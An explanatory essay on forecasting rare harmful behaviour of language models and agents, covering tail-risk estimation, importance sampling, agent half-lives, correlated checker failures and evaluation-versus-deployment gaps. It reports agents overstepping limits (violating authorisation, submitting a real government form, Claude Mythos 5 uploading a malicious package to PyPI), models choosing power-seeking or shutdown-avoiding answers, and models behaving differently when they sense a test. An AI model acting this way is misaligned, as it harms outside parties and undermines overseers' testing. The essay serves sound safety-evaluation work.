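Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send it billions a day. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent, but a test of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly find none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate the risk at the larger scale from the smaller test.

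They rely on the fact that a model's replies vary. A query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The chance that a single reply to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour is the query's elicitation probability, *p*. The method has four steps:

1. Take a few hundred queries like those that users will send, and estimate *p* for each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
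3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
4. For a deployment with *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*. The line then gives the score that about one query in *n* will exceed, *ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability of e^(−e^(−*ψ*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. The far tail of many distributions takes one of a few standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

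The line means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1 per cent have a *p* of at least 1 in 10,000 and the worst 0.1 per cent have at least 1 in 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 5.2 and 3.9, so the worst query among 10,000 should have a *p* of about 0.6 per cent, and the worst among 100,000 about 2 per cent.

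Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000, or 500,000 for the chance of at least one bad output. For comparison they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries, not just the worst ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

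| Quantity forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest *p* among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with *p* above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. However, 72 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten, so some very poor forecasts raised the average. The tail method underestimated the highest *p* in 34 per cent of cases and the log-normal curve did so in 72 per cent, so the tail method's mistakes were more often on the cautious side.

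Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which can be computed directly from the model. In a smaller test with sampled replies, the method correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the worst query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time.

A second set of tests is closer to the behaviour of agents. The researchers generated 100,000 instructions that assign the model a role, such as health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve. The advantage was smaller when no test prompt had produced a bad choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors were then 0.14 and 0.18. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may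 also differ from what it does with real tools.

### Estimating the tail for one query

Step 1 takes the most work, because measuring a very small *p* by repetition takes thousands of replies per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five publicly available models. They showed that testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it produced only its most likely reply, but to 74 per cent at least once when it produced 10,000 replies to each.

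Importance sampling, which engineers also use for rare crashes in a simulator, can estimate how often a language model gives harmful replies with fewer samples than brute-force sampling. In one study, the samples came from a copy of the model with a fixed pattern added to its internal activity to make harmful replies more common. The results were then reweighted to correct for this change. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

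They then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without using any tricks meant to get around the model's training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the harm probability of a model called Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 per cent. A test that uses one wording per request can therefore be wrong by a factor of about 200,000, so a developer needs to test many wordings of each request as well as many replies.

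Angell and colleagues also used 30 per cent of the reworded queries to forecast the worst cases in the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were close. But they divided the queries at random, so most of the 309 original requests would have had some wordings in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but much weaker evidence that it works for new kinds of request.

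The method requires access to the model's parameters, so a customer who buys an agent as a service can't use it. The experiments cover only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer exchanges, in which the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its turns. This product can vary so much between runs that a few unusual ones could dominate the estimate. For example, if the altered model is twice as likely as the original to produce each of a run's 20 turns, that run has a weight of about one in a million.

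### Long tasks

A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with a probability of 99 per cent, the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, the probability of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent would need to get about 99.9 per cent of its steps right to finish 90 per cent of such tasks. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent per step and it completes 61 per cent of the tasks.

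The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a continuous version in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with the length of the task measured by how long a skilled person would need. The probability of success is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

where *H* is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. The model gives a quick way to convert between levels of reliability. An agent should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

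The organisation METR estimates the length of task that AI agents can complete at success rates of 50 and 80 per cent. In early 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were about six hours and about one hour. Given the six-hour figure, a constant hazard would put the 80 per cent level at nearly two hours, so the constant-hazard model overestimates the length of task that this agent could complete fairly reliably. METR reads both figures off a single fitted curve, so this comparison tests the curve's overall slope rather than two separate measurements.

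The mismatch doesn't show that the hazard changes during a task, because some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent fails once an hour on average in half of its tasks and once in 50 hours in the other half, with a constant hazard in each. Across all its tasks, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on those that take half an hour and 50 per cent of the time on those that take 2.9 hours. The ratio between those two lengths is almost the same as in METR's figures. Ord's model could therefore be right about each kind of task and still fail for a mixture of them. A company that knows only an agent's half-life should not use it to calculate which tasks the agent can do with 99 per cent reliability. Measuring success on short tasks like the company's own is safer.

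### Agents that share a model

A common way to catch an agent's mistakes is to have a second agent check its work. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. Engineers therefore can't calculate the chance that two such agents both fail by simply multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

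In some of the hierarchies tested, where one agent assigns work to others that may assign it further, agents violated authorisation more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even though they completed more tasks. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have favoured the longer chain.

Pan and colleagues mention a theoretical result that a chain of agents without new outside information can do worse than one ideal decision-maker with the same information. A checker is therefore likely to be more useful if it gathers its own evidence, for example by running the program that the first agent wrote or looking up the source it cited. A checker built on a different model may also help, though two models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

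The same problem affects the measurements. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to find violations in the logs, and Angell and colleagues used one to recognise harmful replies. Neither set of results will include behaviour that the judging model also classifies as acceptable.

### Tests that differ from use

The forecasts of rare behaviour assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. They hope that past queries represent future ones but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new purposes for it. An agent's surroundings vary even more than its instructions, since every website and file it opens is part of the input.

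Making tests safer can make them less like real use. After the incidents, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and moved some of them to offline copies of websites. These changes protect outsiders, but a copied site may lack the broken tools and exposed tokens that led Claude to misbehave on real ones. Copies can also fail, as when an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice version hadn't loaded or the model had accidentally closed it.

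The agent under test may also have different safeguards from the released product. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a general release. The incidents show what the models could do without those protections, but a failure rate calculated from them would not apply to the released product.

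Agents also change often. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about an agent expires when its model, documents or tools change, and that engineers must retest whatever the change affects. Suppose a company updates its agent every week and the agent does 10,000 tasks a week. Even if the agent never fails, the 3/*t* rule can't be used to show that any one version's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. Some agents also keep memories and permissions from one task to the next, so one mistake can affect every later task, and the runs are no longer independent.

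Reports of incidents in actual use could fill some of the gap. In October, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. But companies rarely record the number of tasks or tool calls behind these cases, so Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes.

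A language model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently as a result, which a car on a test track does not do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. The tasks were long, and each included a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

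In an experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation moved its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction. An agent that treats a test as a measure of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work. So as well as hiding the test, testers need to make sure the situation correctly indicates what the agent's users want.

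The reverse mistake, believing a real network is simulated, can do more damage because an action that would be harmless in a simulation can hurt real people. Anthropic found in September 2026 that during the cybersecurity incidents, Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software.

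Test scores can still help a buyer choose between models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the company's evaluation also tended to behave better in production, although the evaluation gave inaccurate estimates of how often they would respect a warning there. OpenAI therefore combines fixed evaluations with observations from real use and a form of falsification in which AI agents search for misbehaviour.
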